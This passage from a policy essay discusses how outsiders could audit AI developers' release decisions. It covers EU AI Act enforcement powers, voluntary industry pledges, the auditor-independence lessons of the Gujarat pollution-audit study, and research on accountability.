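The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. The EU's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and places extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

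Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. The Commission therefore has the developer's account of its release decision and can ask for records to check it against. A developer that left the Commission's questions unanswered, as DOGE did with GAO's, would risk a large fine.

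The Commission is a regulator and chooses when to use these powers. They do not provide for regular audits of every release, and the public may never see the documents the Commission obtains. The Commission also examines whether a developer complied with EU law, which only partly overlaps with whether the developer followed its own framework.

### Promises made in September 2026

Developers have also made promises that no regulator can enforce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

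Embedded evaluators could be very useful because they might see a decision while staff are making it, before anyone knows which parts will become controversial. But this depends on whether the developer lets them attend meetings and read memos, or only test models. The developer can also withdraw its promise of access, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development.

| Law or promise | Position in December 2026 | Can an outsider see internal decision records? |
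|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, unless the attorney general investigates |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with the main parts due by 2028 and 2029 | Only if the developer agrees |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Not routinely, though future rules might change this |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Yes, if the audit reasonably requires them |
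| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Yes, but only the Commission and experts it appoints |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |

### Who pays the auditor?

The engrossed text of the Illinois bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again the next year. S&P was in a similar position, since banks could take their business to a rating agency with looser criteria.

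There is good evidence that this arrangement distorts audits and that changing it helps. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the payment method may not explain all of the improvement.

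AI audits could adopt the same design. New York will charge large developers a share of its new office's running costs, and a similar levy could pay for auditors whom the state assigns. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer pay for high-assurance audits. For moderate assurance, they would let the developer pay if auditors disclose their terms, have other sources of income and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies.

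### Secrecy and the shortage of experts

Developers can reasonably worry that an auditor will leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Under the engrossed Illinois text, they may require auditors to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", which can see confidential files but take no part in business decisions those files might influence. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

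An audit of a release decision may need less sensitive material than a full security review. The auditor mainly needs test plans, results, approvals and dated versions of the framework, and can often do without the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Weapons-related tests are an exception because their questions and answers may be dangerous. Restrictions on note-taking weaken the audit, because an auditor without a copy of the supporting document will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

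Expertise may be harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous outside assessments of the most capable models. Many of the people with the right knowledge work for developers or used to, so a strict rule on changing jobs would leave even fewer people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for each part of the work.

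This objection is weaker for audits of stated reasons than for audits of whether a model is safe. Ordinary auditors can establish when a threshold changed, which version of a plan staff used and who signed the approval. They need specialists to regrade the answers on a biology test, or to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a capability. The main duties in the state laws also apply to only a few very large companies, so the first audits will not require many auditors.

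### Better decisions or better paperwork?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that audits often produce reassurance without much knowledge of the work itself. He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Because auditors cannot observe everything an organisation does, they tend to check the systems it uses to check itself. The organisation may then have some staff produce documents for the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or staff may change their work to suit what auditors can measure, even if this makes the work worse.

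S&P had several layers of internal checks, yet it misdescribed its method in eight reports. The Illinois audits could miss a failure like this because a large part of each report will assess internal controls. An auditor could approve a well-designed release procedure without finding out whether anyone followed it. The best protection is for auditors to choose several releases and trace each one from the raw test results to the approval.

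Power's criticism also concerns audits meant to improve an organisation's work. An audit of stated reasons can be worthwhile even if the developer's decisions stay the same, because it helps customers and regulators judge whether to believe the developer's explanations. But if staff respond by writing less down, as officials may do, auditors will gradually lose their evidence.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on whether people decide better when they expect to explain themselves, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They found that the effect depends heavily on when people learn that they will have to give reasons, and on whom they expect to face. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn this before forming an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask, and if people do not know what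 the audience wants to hear.

In one experiment, Tetlock had participants read evidence from a murder case. People usually give too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants avoided this mistake if they knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they learned this only afterward.

People asked to justify a view they have already committed to mostly defend it. When Tetlock and two colleagues asked participants to justify opinions they had already stated, their reasoning became more rigid and one-sided. Participants who knew their audience's opinion before stating their own tended to move towards it. In another study in the review, people who expected to be judged on results put more money into an already failing investment than people who expected to be judged on how they had decided.

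Accountability has little effect on errors that people lack the training to recognise, and it can make them give more weight to irrelevant information, perhaps because ignoring it would be hard to justify. Most of these experiments were short and had little at stake, so they are only a rough guide to how a company will behave.

They still suggest that an AI audit is most likely to improve a decision if staff know about it before they test the model. With an annual audit, staff know in advance that someone will compare their decision with the published rule. If they first hear of an audit when the launch date is set and the marketing is ready, they are more likely to improve their defence of the release than the decision itself. Staff should also expect questions about how they handled the evidence, and nothing should suggest that the auditor hopes for a particular answer.

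The Gujarat experiment is the best reason to think that honest audits can change what companies do as well as what they write. But a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's pollution, while an auditor has no comparable way to check a judgement that a model is "far from" replacing a developer's researchers.
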